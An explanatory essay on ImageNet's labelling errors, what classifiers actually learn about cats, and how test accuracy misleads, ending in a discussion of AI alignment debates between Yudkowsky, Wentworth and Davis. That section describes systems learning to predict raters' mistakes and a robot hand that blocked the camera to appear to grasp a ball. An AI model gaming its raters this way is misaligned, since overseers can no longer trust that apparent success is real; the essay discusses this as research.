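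Their other figures give a minimum for how often EVA-02 repeats a rejected label. Its answers match the original labels on 91.33% of the 48,114 images that show something on ImageNet's list, or about 43,943 images. Where the original label was acceptable, EVA-02 gave an acceptable answer for about 42,570 images, so at most that many of the matches are to acceptable labels. The remaining matches, at least 1,370 or so, are to labels that the annotators rejected. That is at least about a third of the 4,150 rejected labels. Chance is very unlikely to explain this, because EVA-02 chooses from a thousand classes.

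Some of these errors may not come from wrong training labels. Volkov and colleagues show an image of a sidewinder, an American rattlesnake, that ImageNet labels as a Saharan horned viper. The two snakes look almost identical to non-experts, so a classifier trained on perfect labels might also confuse them. The figures don't separate such confusions from errors that better labels would have prevented.

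### Relabelling the training set

A more direct test is to change the training labels and retrain. ImageNet-1k has 1.28 million training images, too many for most groups to check by hand, so researchers have used other models to relabel them. *Re-labeling ImageNet* (2021) used a strong classifier to label each region of each image and reported better results on ImageNet and other tasks.

Chen, Harun and Kanan (2026) built on that work in *Unlocking ImageNet's Multi-Object Nature*. They used a vision model trained without labels to mark out the objects in each picture. They selected the regions that best matched the picture's original label and trained a small classifier to name them. They then ran this classifier on every region, so that a picture labelled "pug" could also get the labels "park bench" and "water bottle". About 20.5% of the training images got two or more labels.

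They trained several network designs from scratch on the old and the new labels. The table gives results for three sizes of one design, a vision transformer. ReaL is a set of validation labels from 2020 that allows several correct labels per image. They then trained the networks further on COCO, a collection of everyday scenes, and on PASCAL VOC. The scores on these two datasets, out of 100, measure how well a network finds all the classes present.

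| Network | Accuracy, original validation labels | Accuracy, ReaL | COCO score | PASCAL VOC score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 81.4% → 82.0% | 87.0% → 88.1% | 79.1 → 83.3 | 91.0 → 93.3 |
| Base | 83.7% → 83.4% | 88.2% → 88.8% | 83.0 → 84.7 | 92.7 → 94.5 |
| Large | 84.6% → 84.3% | 88.6% → 89.3% | 84.8 → 86.4 | 93.4 → 95.0 |

The new labels helped most on COCO and PASCAL VOC, where pictures often show several objects. The two larger networks did slightly worse on the original validation labels and better on every other test. They may have learned fewer of the patterns peculiar to the old labels, though the drop of 0.3 percentage points is only about 150 images.

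These gains come mainly from adding missing labels, so they are weaker evidence about the effect of correcting wrong ones. The small classifier learned its classes from the original labels. In their main experiments, Chen and colleagues also kept each picture's original label as a training target, because that gave the best results overall. A picture of a tiger labelled "tiger cat" might therefore gain the label "tiger" but would keep the wrong one.

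The method also does not resolve the overlap between tabbies and tiger cats. Chen and colleagues assign one label to each region and acknowledge that this fails when two classes describe the same thing. *Unlocking ImageNet's Multi-Object Nature* lists more than thirty such pairs, including "laptop" and "notebook", but none involve cats. Allowing for the listed pairs raised accuracy on ReaL further, by up to about 0.3 points.

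The relabelling also introduced some errors. A reviewer looked at 50 validation images for which the method had proposed more labels than ReaL, and found 26% of the extra labels wrong. The most common reason was that the object had no class on ImageNet's list, so the method assigned the nearest one. For example, it labelled other stuffed toys "teddy bear", and could easily do the same with a plush cat. Kisel and colleagues found that about 5% of the validation images they relabelled showed nothing on the list.

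### Finding suspect labels automatically

Since a classifier often gives the right answer despite a wrong label, its disagreements with the labels can help people find errors. The simplest method is to flag every picture where the classifier's best guess differs from the label. The classifier must not have trained on that picture, because it might otherwise have memorised the label. People usually ensure this by splitting the dataset into parts and checking each part with a classifier trained on the rest.

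Classifiers are more confident about some classes than others, and a method called *confident learning* allows for this. As Hao, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *When Models Know When They Do Not Know*, describe it, the method first computes a classifier's average confidence in each class, over the pictures that carry that class's label:

$$\bar{c}(y) = \text{average of } c(x, y) \text{ over all pictures } x \text{ labelled } y$$

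For each picture, the method considers only the classes to which the classifier gives a probability above that class's average, and picks the most probable of these. If that class differs from the label, the method flags the picture. Suppose the average is 0.7 for "cat" and 0.95 for "truck". The method would flag a picture labelled "dog" if the classifier gave "cat" a probability of 0.75, but not if it gave "truck" the same probability.

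Hao and colleagues propose using two classifiers and flagging a picture only when both disagree with its label. Requiring both classifiers to be confident as well gives fewer but more reliable flags. On half of ImageNet's validation set, their method flagged 994 pictures that confident learning had not, and human checkers judged about 66.5% of these to have faulty labels. Confident learning flagged 82 that their method had not, and the checkers judged about 53.7% of those faulty. The checkers counted second objects in a picture and overlapping classes as faults, so a label counted as faulty was not always plainly wrong.

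Flags like these are useful when most of the labels for a kind of picture are correct. When most of them are wrong, the classifier has learned the error and agrees with it. This is what the simplest method would do with the examples above, if the classifier had learned the shares of the labels exactly:

| Picture and label | Classifier's probabilities | Flagged? | Is the label wrong? |
|---|---|---|---|
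| Tiger labelled "tiger cat" | 81% "tiger", 19% "tiger cat" | Yes | Yes |
| Plush cat labelled "cat" | 90% "cat" | No | Yes, if toys don't count |
| Plush cat labelled "not a cat" | 90% "cat" | Yes | No, if toys don't count |
| Striped house cat labelled "tiger cat" | 57% "tabby", 43% "tiger cat" | Yes | No |

The method finds the tigers, but it passes the nine in ten plush cats with the wrong label and flags the one in ten labelled correctly. A project that accepted its suggestions without checking them would end up with every plush cat labelled "cat". Confident learning might not flag the correct labels, depending on the class averages, but it would not flag the wrong ones either.

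A rough comparison suggests that confident learning misses many label errors. *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets* used it to pick out suspect labels in ImageNet's validation set, had people check them, and identified 2,916 errors, or about 6% of the images. Volkov and colleagues had annotators go through every image and estimated that about 12% of the labels were wrong. The two projects defined errors differently, so stricter class definitions or images with no valid class may explain some of the difference.

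A second classifier helps only if it makes different mistakes from the first. Hao and colleagues note that their method works better when the two models are more independent. Two classifiers trained on the same labels are likely to learn the same systematic errors, even if their designs differ greatly, just as two annotators can share a misconception about Burmese cats.

A model trained on other data is a better check on ImageNet's labels. OpenCLIP, which learned from captions on the web, picked out the tigers among the images labelled "tiger cat". People still need to check such models' answers. Volkov and colleagues describe a set of difficult images on which GPT-4o, a multimodal language model, disagreed with their trained annotators. In about half of the cases, the annotators accepted the model's answer or added it to their own. In the rest, they judged that their original answer was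 right.

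## Does a trained classifier recognise cats, or what people call cats?

A classifier can learn the mistakes in its labels. Even perfect labels would leave some doubt about what it had learned, because several rules can fit the same labels. A classifier that answers "cat" for every cat in its training set might be picking out members of the species, things that look like cats to people, pictures that annotators would label "cat", or anything with cat-like fur. These rules give different answers only for unusual pictures.

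| Photograph | Member of the species | Looks like a cat | Annotators would label it "cat" | Has cat-like fur |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear tabby | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Hairless cat | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Dog that everyone takes for a cat | No | Yes | Yes | Probably |
| Plush cat, if annotators ignore a rule against toys | No | Depends on the question | Yes | Perhaps |
| Close-up of a tabby's flank | Yes | Not clearly | Probably not | Yes |

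No image classifier can follow the species rule exactly, because its only input is pixels. If a photograph of a cat and a photograph of a dog had identical pixels, the classifier would have to give the same answer for both. At best, it can follow a rule about appearance that nearly always agrees with the species rule.

Unusual pictures are also rare in training sets. If two rules disagree about one picture in 10,000, a set of 5,000 pictures has a 61% chance of containing no such picture. If it contains one, a classifier with the wrong rule loses only 0.02 percentage points of accuracy on the set. The rule a classifier learns then depends mostly on other factors, such as the network's design and which patterns are easiest to learn.

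### A horse, or a cow at night

Philosophers call a version of this puzzle the *disjunction problem*, a name Jerry Fodor gave it in the 1980s. Suppose that seeing a horse puts you in a certain mental state, and that the state means "horse" because horses cause it. On a dark night, a cow may cause the same state. By the same reasoning, the state should mean "horse or cow seen at night". But then you have made no mistake about the cow, since it fits that meaning. A theory of meaning has to exclude the cow from what the state means in order to allow for mistakes.

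If a classifier labels a plush cat as "cat", we can say either that it has made a mistake about cats or that it has correctly recognised a member of the category "cat or plush cat".

Fred Dretske suggested that a state gets its meaning during a learning period, when a teacher corrects the learner, which resembles training a classifier. Fodor objected that a cow at night would also have caused the learner's "horse" state during that period, if one had come along. Similarly, a classifier might have labelled a plush cat "cat" throughout training, and nobody would have known because the training set didn't contain one.

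Fodor's own answer was that cows cause the "horse" state only because horses do, while horses would still cause it if cows didn't. Engineers could test this on a classifier by retraining it with different images. If they removed the real cats from the training data, it would probably stop answering "cat" for plush ones. If they instead added plush cats labelled "not a cat", it would still recognise real ones. These results would be a good reason to say that its answer means "cat" and not "cat or plush cat". But they wouldn't show whether it means "cat" or "thing that looks like a cat", because the classifier identifies real cats only by their looks too.

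Other philosophers, such as Ruth Millikan, hold that a state means whatever it has the function of detecting. A classifier's function is ambiguous for images that people label wrongly, because its makers want it to detect cats, but the training procedure selected its parameters for matching labels.

It may be more useful to ask what someone expects to happen next. A person who mistakes a cow for a horse in the dark will be surprised when somebody turns on a light. An ordinary image classifier has no such expectations because it predicts only a label. By this test, it is wrong about a plush cat only if annotators would have labelled the toy differently. A multimodal language model can answer further questions, and if its answers describe the toy as a cat made of polyester, it has clearly not mistaken the toy for an animal.

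### A cat with an elephant's skin

Researchers can find out which rule a classifier follows by showing it pictures that would get different labels under different rules. Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues did this for shape and surface texture in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (2018). They tested ResNet-50, a convolutional neural network (CNN), the standard type of image classifier at the time. It classed a photograph of a cat as a tabby with 71.1% confidence. The researchers then used a program to replace the cat's surface texture with elephant skin, keeping its shape. ResNet-50's top answer became "Indian elephant", at 63.9%, followed by a lemur and a black swan.

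They made 1,280 such pictures from 16 everyday categories, including cats, dogs, bottles and clocks. People saw each picture for 0.3 seconds and then clicked on one of 16 icons. Among answers that matched either the shape or the texture, 95.9% of people's answers matched the shape. The figure was 22.1% for ResNet-50 and between 17.2% and 42.9% for three other networks.

Texture may be enough to match most of ImageNet's labels. Geirhos and colleagues also tested networks that can use only small patches of a picture and cannot relate one patch to another. A network limited to patches 9 pixels wide had the correct class among its top five predictions for 70.0% of ImageNet's validation images, compared with 92.9% for ResNet-50.

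They then repainted ImageNet's training images in the styles of randomly chosen paintings, which made texture useless as a clue. After training on these images, ResNet-50 classified the test images by shape 81% of the time. Because the labels had not changed, they could not have determined which rule the network learned.

Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, dispute the original test. They point out that the elephant skin covered the background as well as the cat, that the textures included colour and bits of outline, and that the icons showed silhouettes, which may have led people to favour shape. Their own test removes one kind of information at a time. They cut pictures into 9 or 36 pieces and shuffled them, smoothed away fine texture, or removed the colour. Twenty people and a range of networks classified the altered pictures.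 The table shows how much of their normal accuracy they kept.

| | 9 pieces shuffled | 36 pieces shuffled | Texture smoothed | Colour removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 96.5% | 76.3% | 97.9% | 99.9% |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83.2% | 27.6% | 79.5% | 92.4% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94.3% | 61.8% | 86.7% | 94.8% |
| CLIP, a vision-language model | 95.9% | 75.8% | 94.9% | 98.4% |

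A network that relied only on fur should perform well on shuffled images, since every piece still shows the fur. The basic ResNet-50 performed very badly with 36 pieces, so Burgert and colleagues conclude that it relies on local shape, meaning the shape of an object's parts rather than its whole outline. Shuffling also creates artificial edges, which may cause errors for other reasons, and smoothing leaves some texture behind. Even so, the results are hard to explain if the network uses only fur. Of all the networks tested, CLIP came closest to human performance on both shuffling tests and on smoothed texture.

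Another problem is that people often can't tell what the mixed pictures show. *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports a test in which 88 people tried to name the shapes and textures. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, they scored 0.73 for the shapes and only 0.29 for the textures. Kim and colleagues also object to reporting only a ratio, because a network that recognises 8% of the shapes and 2% of the textures has the same ratio as one that recognises 80% and 20%.

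They built a replacement from classes that people recognise easily by shape, such as clocks, or by texture, such as strawberries. ResNet-50's preference for texture was 0.77 on the old test, where 0.5 means no preference, and 0.49 on the new one. However, the new test shows shapes and textures in separate pictures, so it measures how well a network can use each clue alone, while the old one measured which clue the network follows when the two conflict. A network could use both clues equally well and still label the altered cat an elephant.

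The elephant-skinned cat is good evidence that an older network's category differed from people's, but much weaker evidence that the network's category was simply "things with cat fur". The later tests suggest that newer training methods have narrowed the difference between networks' categories and people's.

### Patterns that people can't see

Classifiers can also use patterns that are invisible to people. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, define a feature as any function *f* that turns a picture *x* into a number, such as how furry it is. Let *y* be 1 for a cat and −1 for anything else, and scale *f* so that its average is zero. The feature is useful if it tends to go with the label:

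$$\mathbb{E}[\,y \cdot f(x)\,] \ge \rho > 0$$

It is *robust* if this remains true after the most damaging small change *δ* that someone could make to each picture:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\,\min_{\delta}\; y \cdot f(x+\delta)\right] \ge \gamma > 0$$

Pointed ears are a robust feature, since small changes to the pixels won't remove them. A faint pattern in the pixel values may be useful but not robust, because someone could reverse it without visibly changing the picture.

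Ilyas and colleagues tested whether such patterns are enough to learn from, using CIFAR-10 and a reduced version of ImageNet with a few broad classes. For each ordinary picture, they chose another class, changed the pixels very slightly until a trained classifier assigned the picture to that class, and made that class the new label. A picture that plainly shows a cat might now be labelled "dog". They then trained new classifiers on these apparently mislabelled pictures and tested them on normal photographs with their original labels.

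| Training set | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 | Accuracy on reduced ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary pictures and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered pictures, new class chosen at random | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered pictures, new class fixed by the old one | 43.7% | 64.4% |

The last row is the most surprising. Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, giving each class the label of the next one on the list. In CIFAR-10, cats became "deer" and birds became "cat". A classifier that learned what people see in these pictures would call nearly every real cat a deer, and its accuracy would be close to zero. The trained classifier's accuracy was 43.7%, compared with 10% for guessing. It must have picked up faint patterns that go with real cats, even though every visible clue pointed to the wrong answer.

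Crawford and colleagues add that some altered pictures fool only the network they were designed for. When the researchers slightly cropped, rotated or recoloured these pictures, the network went back to its original answer about 86% of the time, compared with about 5% for ordinary altered pictures. Training on the network-specific pictures does not produce a classifier that works on normal photographs. A fooled classifier is therefore not always evidence of a hidden pattern, although it usually was when the alterations were larger.

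Ilyas and colleagues argue that ears and a tail are no more natural to a classifier than any other pattern that predicts the label. A classifier that relies on patterns people can't see has learned the wrong thing, however accurate it is, if a cat is whatever looks like a cat to people. But if a cat is a member of a species, those patterns are legitimate evidence, just as DNA is when a zoologist uses it to identify a wildcat, even though nobody can see it in the animal's coat.

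But the patterns might come from how people took, selected or shrank CIFAR-10's cat pictures rather than from the cats themselves, because the normal photographs in the test came from the same dataset as the training pictures. Ruling this out would require testing the classifiers on cat photographs from another source.

### The cat neuron

All of these classifiers learned from labels, so they could have learned something about the people who wrote them, which a network trained without labels can't have done. For *Building High-level Features Using Large Scale Unsupervised Learning* (2011), Le, Ranzato and colleagues at Google and Stanford took one frame from each of 10 million YouTube videos. They trained a network with a billion parameters to compress and reconstruct each frame, without any labels for what the frames showed. Training took three days on 1,000 machines.

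They then looked for single units, or neurons, that responded to particular things. They tested each neuron on 10,000 cat faces and 18,409 other pictures, and counted an output above a threshold as "cat". The best neuron classified 74.8% of the pictures correctly. They also computed the picture that would make this neuron respond most strongly, and it resembled a cat's face.

The famous neuron was not a good cat detector. It classified 74.8% of the test pictures correctly, but always answering "no" would have scored 64.8%, because that share of the pictures were not cats. If the neuron responded to 60% of the cat faces, an accuracy of 74.8% means it also responded to about 17% of the other pictures. The researchers chose the neuron and its threshold because they did best on these same test pictures, which inflates the accuracy. This selection can't explain all of the neuron's advantage over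 always answering "no", because the best neuron in an untrained copy of the network reached only 66.0%.

The experiment therefore supports the claim that ordinary pictures contain enough regularity for a network to begin to separate cat faces from other things without any cat labels. The network learned only what cat faces look like, and people still needed labelled pictures to find the neuron that responded to them and name it.

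### Which is the odd one out?

A classifier may identify cats correctly and still represent them as very different from the things people consider similar to cats. Researchers at Google DeepMind and elsewhere examined this in Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues (2025), *Aligning machine and human visual representations across abstraction levels*. They compared people's and models' choices of the odd one out among three pictures. A model represents each picture as a list of numbers, so the researchers paired the two pictures with the most similar lists and counted the third as the model's choice.

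*Teaching AI to see the world more like we do* (Lampinen and Greff, 2025) gives an example in which the task is to pick the odd one out from a fox, a starfish and a cat. Most people pick the starfish, but most of the models tested picked the cat because they relied on superficial features such as texture and background colour.

The main test had three kinds of question. Coarse questions used pictures from very different categories, fine questions used pictures from a single category, and boundary questions used two pictures from one class and one from another. The table shows how often the models agreed with the majority of people, before and after an adjustment. Guessing would produce agreement 33% of the time.

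| Question | Agreement among people | Models before | Models after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coarse | 61.9% | 36.1–57.4% | 65.7–68.6% |
| Fine | 65.9% | 46.0–62.9% | 58.9–62.9% |
| Boundary | 89.2% | 70.4–93.7% | Up to 93.2% |

Models trained on labels did well on the boundary questions, and the best scored 93.7%. A smaller classifier of the same type scored 36.1% on the coarse questions, barely better than guessing. This makes sense, because training on labels penalises a classifier for confusing a cat with a fox but doesn't teach it which of the two is more like a starfish. The two multimodal language models in the study, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro, roughly matched or slightly outperformed the better unadjusted models.

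To adjust the models, the researchers began with 4.7 million odd-one-out answers that 12,340 people had given about pictures of 1,854 objects. There were too few pictures to retrain a large model directly, so they took one existing model, left it unchanged, and fitted a linear transformation to its output so that its choices resembled people's. They used the model with this transformation as a "teacher" to answer 10 million new questions about ImageNet pictures, and trained the other models on its answers.

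After this, pictures of the same kind of animal moved closer together in the models' representations, and pictures of unrelated things moved apart. In one classifier, lizards, which had been close to plants and fruit, moved towards other animals. The models' uncertainty also began to correlate with how long people took to answer. When the researchers gave models a single labelled example of each class in a new dataset, the adjusted versions did better in 32 of 40 comparisons.

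The adjusted models agreed with the majority on coarse questions more often than people agreed with each other. This does not mean that they recognise things better than people do, because the right answer was whatever most people chose, and one person often disagrees with the majority. The adjustment brought the models closer to people's sense of similarity, which would include any resemblances that mislead people. Muttenthaler and colleagues acknowledge that human judgement is flawed and that perfect agreement with it may not be desirable.

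### Learning the category or learning the raters

People who work on AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people want, face the same question about categories much harder to define than "cat". They can't write down what "good" means, so they rely on examples or people's ratings. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the subject, argued in 2008 that no set of training examples can fully convey the boundaries of such a category. A system that learned about smiles from photographs might count a microscopic smiley face as a smile, because no example had ruled it out.

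The texture experiments support the general point, since ImageNet's labels did not settle whether a cat's shape or its surface mattered, and the same network learned different answers from different training pictures. They also suggest adding examples for which the possible rules give different labels, but someone has to think of those examples first. Critics of Yudkowsky's argument note that language models now answer the smiley-face question correctly. Defenders reply that a system can know what people would say without making that its goal.

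Yudkowsky later added a stronger claim, quoted in full in *On the lethality of biased human reward ratings*, a 2023 dialogue between John Wentworth and Eli Tyre. Human raters, he wrote, make "regular, compactly describable, predictable errors", so the best way to predict their ratings is to predict their errors as well. On this view, the data favour the wrong boundary rather than just leaving it open. *[ASoT] Some thoughts on human abstractions* makes the same argument about trees. A convincing fake tree can fool people, so a system that has to predict what people call a tree does better by learning how they judge than by learning what a tree is. The essay adds that "actually a tree" may not have a precise meaning.

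The alignment researcher Wentworth is more hopeful about part of this. In *Alignment By Default* (2020), he argues that "tree" is a *natural abstraction*. The exact position of each molecule in a tree makes no difference to anything far away, because random disturbances wipe out its effects. The information that survives is a short summary useful for many predictions, so very different learners should all arrive at it. He points out that networks trained without labels often have a single neuron, or a simple combination of a few, that responds to trees.

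The cat neuron weakly supports this idea, since its accuracy was only 74.8%. The odd-one-out study is better evidence. The teacher model's choices matched people's 61.7% of the time, and the maximum possible was about 67% because people disagree with each other. Since the researchers had only applied a linear transformation, much of the information about how people group things must already have been in the model. But the invisible patterns in CIFAR-10 show that a network can also rely on regularities that people don't use. *MAME*, a 2026 study of vision in people and models, similarly reports that the two agree about high-level features of images but differ in low-level processing.

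Wentworth's main concern is whether a network that has a concept will use it to answer. Suppose a network already has a concept of a living cat, and we train it on 5,000 pictures that include 50 plush cats. The labelling rule excludes toys, but annotators have labelled 45 of the plush cats "cat". The network would match only 5 of those 50 labels by using its concept, but 45 by modelling the annotators. The difference is only 0.8% of the training set, but training will push the network towards modelling the annotators. If the set included only one plush cat, the network would gain almost nothing by doing so.

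Wentworth therefore thinks that training on people's judgements could work if the data were good enough to point to the right concept but too noisy for the system to learn how people made those judgements. He doubts that the range of data quality meeting both conditions is wide, or even that it exists. He put the chance that this would work for human values at 10–20%, assuming the system already had the concept. In the later dialogue, he expects a system trained hard on ratings to end up aimed at the rating process. Tyre suggests that a huge number of varied examples might specify the concept in every respect that matters. For cats, this would work only if the examples varied in the right ways, since a trillion photographs of living cats would not settle whether toy cats count.

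### Davis's objection

The writer Zack Davis put the case against Yudkowsky's stronger claim in a fictional debate between an optimist and a pessimist. The optimist cites experiments by Rolnick and colleagues in which networks learned to read digits even when wrong labels far outnumbered correct ones. The optimist then asks why, if networks can tolerate so many bad labels, biased ratings should lead to disaster and not just to slightly worse performance.

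Wentworth answered that in those experiments the correct label was still the most common one for each kind of picture. When the researchers made one wrong label as common as the correct one, accuracy fell from nearly 90% to about 50%. He argued from this that a network will learn a wrong answer if most people give that same answer. An objector replied that if predictable errors were so harmful, performance should get steadily worse as they become more frequent, and it mostly didn't. Wentworth replied that the researchers scored only a network's single best guess, which doesn't change until a wrong label becomes the most common one.

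Wentworth is right about this, and the same reasoning applies to mislabelled plush cats. Another participant noted that accuracy in one experiment fell sooner than Wentworth's explanation implies, possibly because the network had too little data to average out the noise.

He also cited an experiment by OpenAI in which a strong language model was trained on a weaker model's answers. He estimated from the published graphs that the strong model was wrong about 34% of the time and that 28 of those percentage points came from copying the weaker model. A critic replied that the strong model would have made some of the same mistakes even with correct labels, because the same questions are hard for both models. The evidence that EVA-02 repeats ImageNet's rejected labels has the same weakness.

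Davis also asked how much harm the errors do, and the cat experiments support him more on this question. A classifier that is wrong about every plush cat can still be right about every tabby. If few plush cats turn up, its performance is only slightly worse, as the optimist says. The harm becomes large if something selects for the mistakes. If a buyer paid a supplier for each delivery that the classifier accepted as a cat, every delivery might soon be a toy, because plush cats are cheaper and easier to ship.

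Yudkowsky and Wentworth expect this kind of search from a capable system that aims for high ratings. Wentworth's example is a simulated robot hand that learned from people's judgements of video clips. It was supposed to grasp a ball, but it learned to move between the ball and the camera, which looked like grasping. Davis replies that the hand learned everything by trial and error from ratings, whereas a language model first learns from a huge amount of text, and its makers then use ratings to adjust it only a little. Davis argues that this gives the language model less opportunity to drift towards whatever fools the raters. Wentworth doubts that this helps, because a model that has learned so much about people will predict their mistakes more easily.

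The vision experiments can't settle that disagreement, because an image classifier doesn't choose the pictures it receives. They come closest when researchers search for the pictures instead. Le and colleagues computed the picture that most strongly activated their neuron and got something like a cat's face. Other researchers start with a photograph of a dog, allow only tiny changes, and get a picture that still looks like a dog to us but that the classifier labels a cat.

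## What does accuracy on a labelled test set measure?

The photographs in an ordinary test set are fixed, so nobody is searching for ones that fool the classifier. But top-1 accuracy only measures how often the classifier's top guess matches the label. The guess, the label or both can be wrong about what a photograph shows, and there are examples of each case among photographs of cats.

| Photograph | Recorded label | Classifier's answer | Label right? | Answer right? | Top-1 result |
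|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A clear Siamese cat | "Siamese cat" | "Siamese cat" | Yes | Yes | Correct |
| A striped house cat | "Tiger cat" | "Tabby" | Yes | Yes | Wrong |
| An Egyptian cat | "Egyptian cat" | "Doormat" | Yes | No | Wrong |
| A tiger | "Tiger cat" | "Tiger" | No | Yes | Wrong |
| A tiger | "Tiger cat" | "Tiger cat" | No | No | Correct |

The second and third rows are real cases from *When does dough become a bagel?* (Vasudevan, Caine and colleagues, 2022), a review of a large classifier's mistakes on ImageNet. The review accepted "tabby" as a second correct label for the striped cat but counted "doormat" as a genuine mistake. In the last row, the label and the classifier both wrongly call a tiger a house cat, so the classifier's answer is marked correct.

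For pictures with only one correct name, a short formula gives the effect of wrong labels. Let *e* be the share of labels that are wrong. On those pictures, let *c* be how often the classifier repeats the wrong label, and *r* how often it names what is really there. Then

$$\text{measured accuracy} - \text{true accuracy} = e\,(c - r)$$

Suppose 10% of the labels in a test set are wrong. Classifier A classifies 95% of the correctly labelled pictures correctly. On the mislabelled ones, it repeats the wrong label half the time and gives the correct answer 30% of the time. Its test score is 90.5%, although it classifies only 88.5% of all the pictures correctly. Classifier B classifies 93% of the correctly labelled pictures and 80% of the mislabelled ones correctly, and never repeats a wrong label. Its test score is 83.7%, although it classifies 91.7% of all the pictures correctly, so the test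 ranks the less accurate classifier higher.

Labelling problems can greatly lower measured accuracy within one class. Each ImageNet class has 50 validation images. If the "tiger cat" class has the same share of tigers as in the training set, about 12 of its validation images show tigers. Suppose the other 38 show striped house cats. A zoologist who labelled the tigers "tiger" and picked at random between "tabby" and "tiger cat" for the house cats would identify every animal correctly but score about 19 out of 50, or 38%.

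Tsipras and colleagues found that people match ImageNet's labels less often than a good classifier does. Annotators chose the main object in each of 10,000 validation images from a short list that included the recorded label. Their choice matched that label about 80% of the time, while EfficientNet-B7, a leading classifier in 2020, scored 84.6% on the full validation set. Some of the classifier's advantage is real skill, since few people can tell 24 breeds of terrier apart. But unlike the annotators, the classifier had also trained on more than a million labels produced by the same procedure.

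Duplicate images show that a classifier can be right without matching the label. Vasudevan and colleagues found 797 validation images that also appear, pixel for pixel, in the training set under a different label. A classifier that had memorised its training set would be marked wrong on all 797. The classifier they studied matched the validation label on 42.5% of them. Experts had relabelled 320 of these images, allowing several labels for each, and by those labels the classifier was right on 93.4% of the 320.

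### Audits of the test labels

ImageNet's workers had been asked whether a picture contains one named thing. Tsipras and colleagues also tested this question by asking annotators about several possible labels for each picture, one at a time. For nearly 40% of the images, annotators accepted another label at least as often as ImageNet's. They sometimes accepted as many as ten labels for a picture in which they saw a single object, but picked far fewer when they had to choose among the labels.

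Two of the pairs that workers confused most were "tabby" with "tiger cat" and "Egyptian cat" with "tiger cat". If workers accept either name, the search that found the picture determines its label. EfficientNet-B7 still averaged 74% accuracy on ten confusing pairs, including both cat pairs. Tsipras and colleagues suggest that the searches returned fairly distinct images for such classes. The classifier may have told tabbies from tiger cats by differences in background or style rather than in the cats themselves.

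In *Are we done with ImageNet?*, Beyer, Hénaff and colleagues (2020) produced the ReaL labels for the whole validation set. They had six models propose labels for each image. If all six agreed with the original label, the team kept it without human review, which settled about half of the images. For the remaining 24,889, five raters judged whether each proposed label was present, and the team combined their answers with Dawid and Skene's method. For images originally labelled as animals, the team also counted the original label as a sixth rater, because it drew indirectly on expert websites, so a wrong "tiger cat" label counted as a vote for keeping that label.

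"Are we done with ImageNet?" found that improvements on the original labels carried over less to its reassessed labels, ReaL, among stronger models. An extra point of accuracy on the original labels went with 0.86 points on ReaL among the weaker half of the models, but only 0.51 among the stronger half. Some of the recent gains came from guessing which of several correct labels ImageNet had recorded. A picture labelled "desktop computer" usually also shows a monitor, a keyboard and a desk, so a model that picked a correct label at random would match the recorded one 30% of the time. Two leading models matched it 71% of the time.

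Vaishaal Shankar and co-workers relied instead on three experts, who in 2020 reviewed the different answers that about 70 models had given for 20,000 of the images, as Vasudevan and colleagues describe. According to *Automated Classification of Model Errors on ImageNet*, researchers score a model by discarding problematic images, counting an answer as correct if the experts marked it correct or unclear, and averaging the accuracy over the classes.

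Vasudevan and colleagues applied this to ViT-3B, a classifier with three billion parameters and a top-1 accuracy of 89.5%. With several labels allowed, it scored 96.3%, which left 676 apparent mistakes. A panel of five examined all of them and dismissed 298, or 44%, because the model's answer was correct or debatable, or the original label was faulty. Of the remaining 378, about 41% were "major" mistakes, which a person who understood the classes would find obviously wrong.

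The panel used the validation images to decide how far each class extended, even when the images conflicted with its own definitions. "Correct" therefore partly means consistent with what ImageNet had collected. By this standard, on a set of 1,000 images, ViT-3B was right 97.8% of the time and the best human tested 97.4%. The human did worse than ViT-3B on animals and other organisms (95.4% against 97.4%) but better on objects (99.0% against 98.1%).

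Wrong test labels can also affect which model someone chooses. *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller, 2021) sorts 2,916 label errors in ImageNet's validation set into four groups. Workers agreed on a replacement label for 1,428 images. They judged that both the original and the suggested label applied to 597 and that neither applied to 293, and they reached no majority on the other 598.

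Correcting these errors did not change the ranking of the models. On the mislabelled images, however, larger models matched the original, wrong labels more often than smaller models did, and the corrected labels less often. Northcutt and colleagues then varied the share of mislabelled images in the test. If this share rose by 6%, the small network ResNet-18 would overtake the larger ResNet-50 on the corrected labels. On CIFAR-10, a rise of 5% would let the smaller of two other networks overtake the larger. CIFAR-10 is far from that point, since they confirmed only 54 errors among its 10,000 test images.

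### Choosing pictures by their share of yes votes

Annotators' votes also determine which pictures enter a test set. A picture's *selection frequency* for a class is the share of annotators who agree that it shows that class. If a dataset's makers require a high selection frequency, they exclude pictures of blurred and half-hidden cats, and the same classifier's accuracy rises.

In 2019, Recht and co-workers repeated ImageNet's procedure to make a new test set, ImageNetV2. Beyer and colleagues report that accuracy fell by about 12%, although improvements on the old images carried over to the new ones. In 2020, Logan Engstrom and co-workers attributed the drop to a statistical bias that the replication had accidentally introduced. The bias arises because a handful of votes gives only a rough estimate of how easy a picture is.

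For example, suppose 90% of annotators would say yes to a clear picture of a cat and 60% would say yes to a hard one. Ten people vote on each picture, and we keep those with exactly eight yes votes. A clear picture has a 19% chance of being kept, and a hard one 12%. Suppose also that a classifier correctly classifies 95% of clear pictures and 60% of hard ones.

| Pictures before the vote | Hard pictures among those kept | Classifier's accuracy |
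|---|---|---|
| One hard for every clear one | 38% | 82% |
| Three hard for every clear one | 65% | 72% |

Every picture kept has the same number of yes votes, but the second set is harder. ImageNet's original images are like the first set because workers had already filtered them once, while fresh search results are more like the second. Matching new pictures to old ones by vote share therefore makes the new test harder than the old one.

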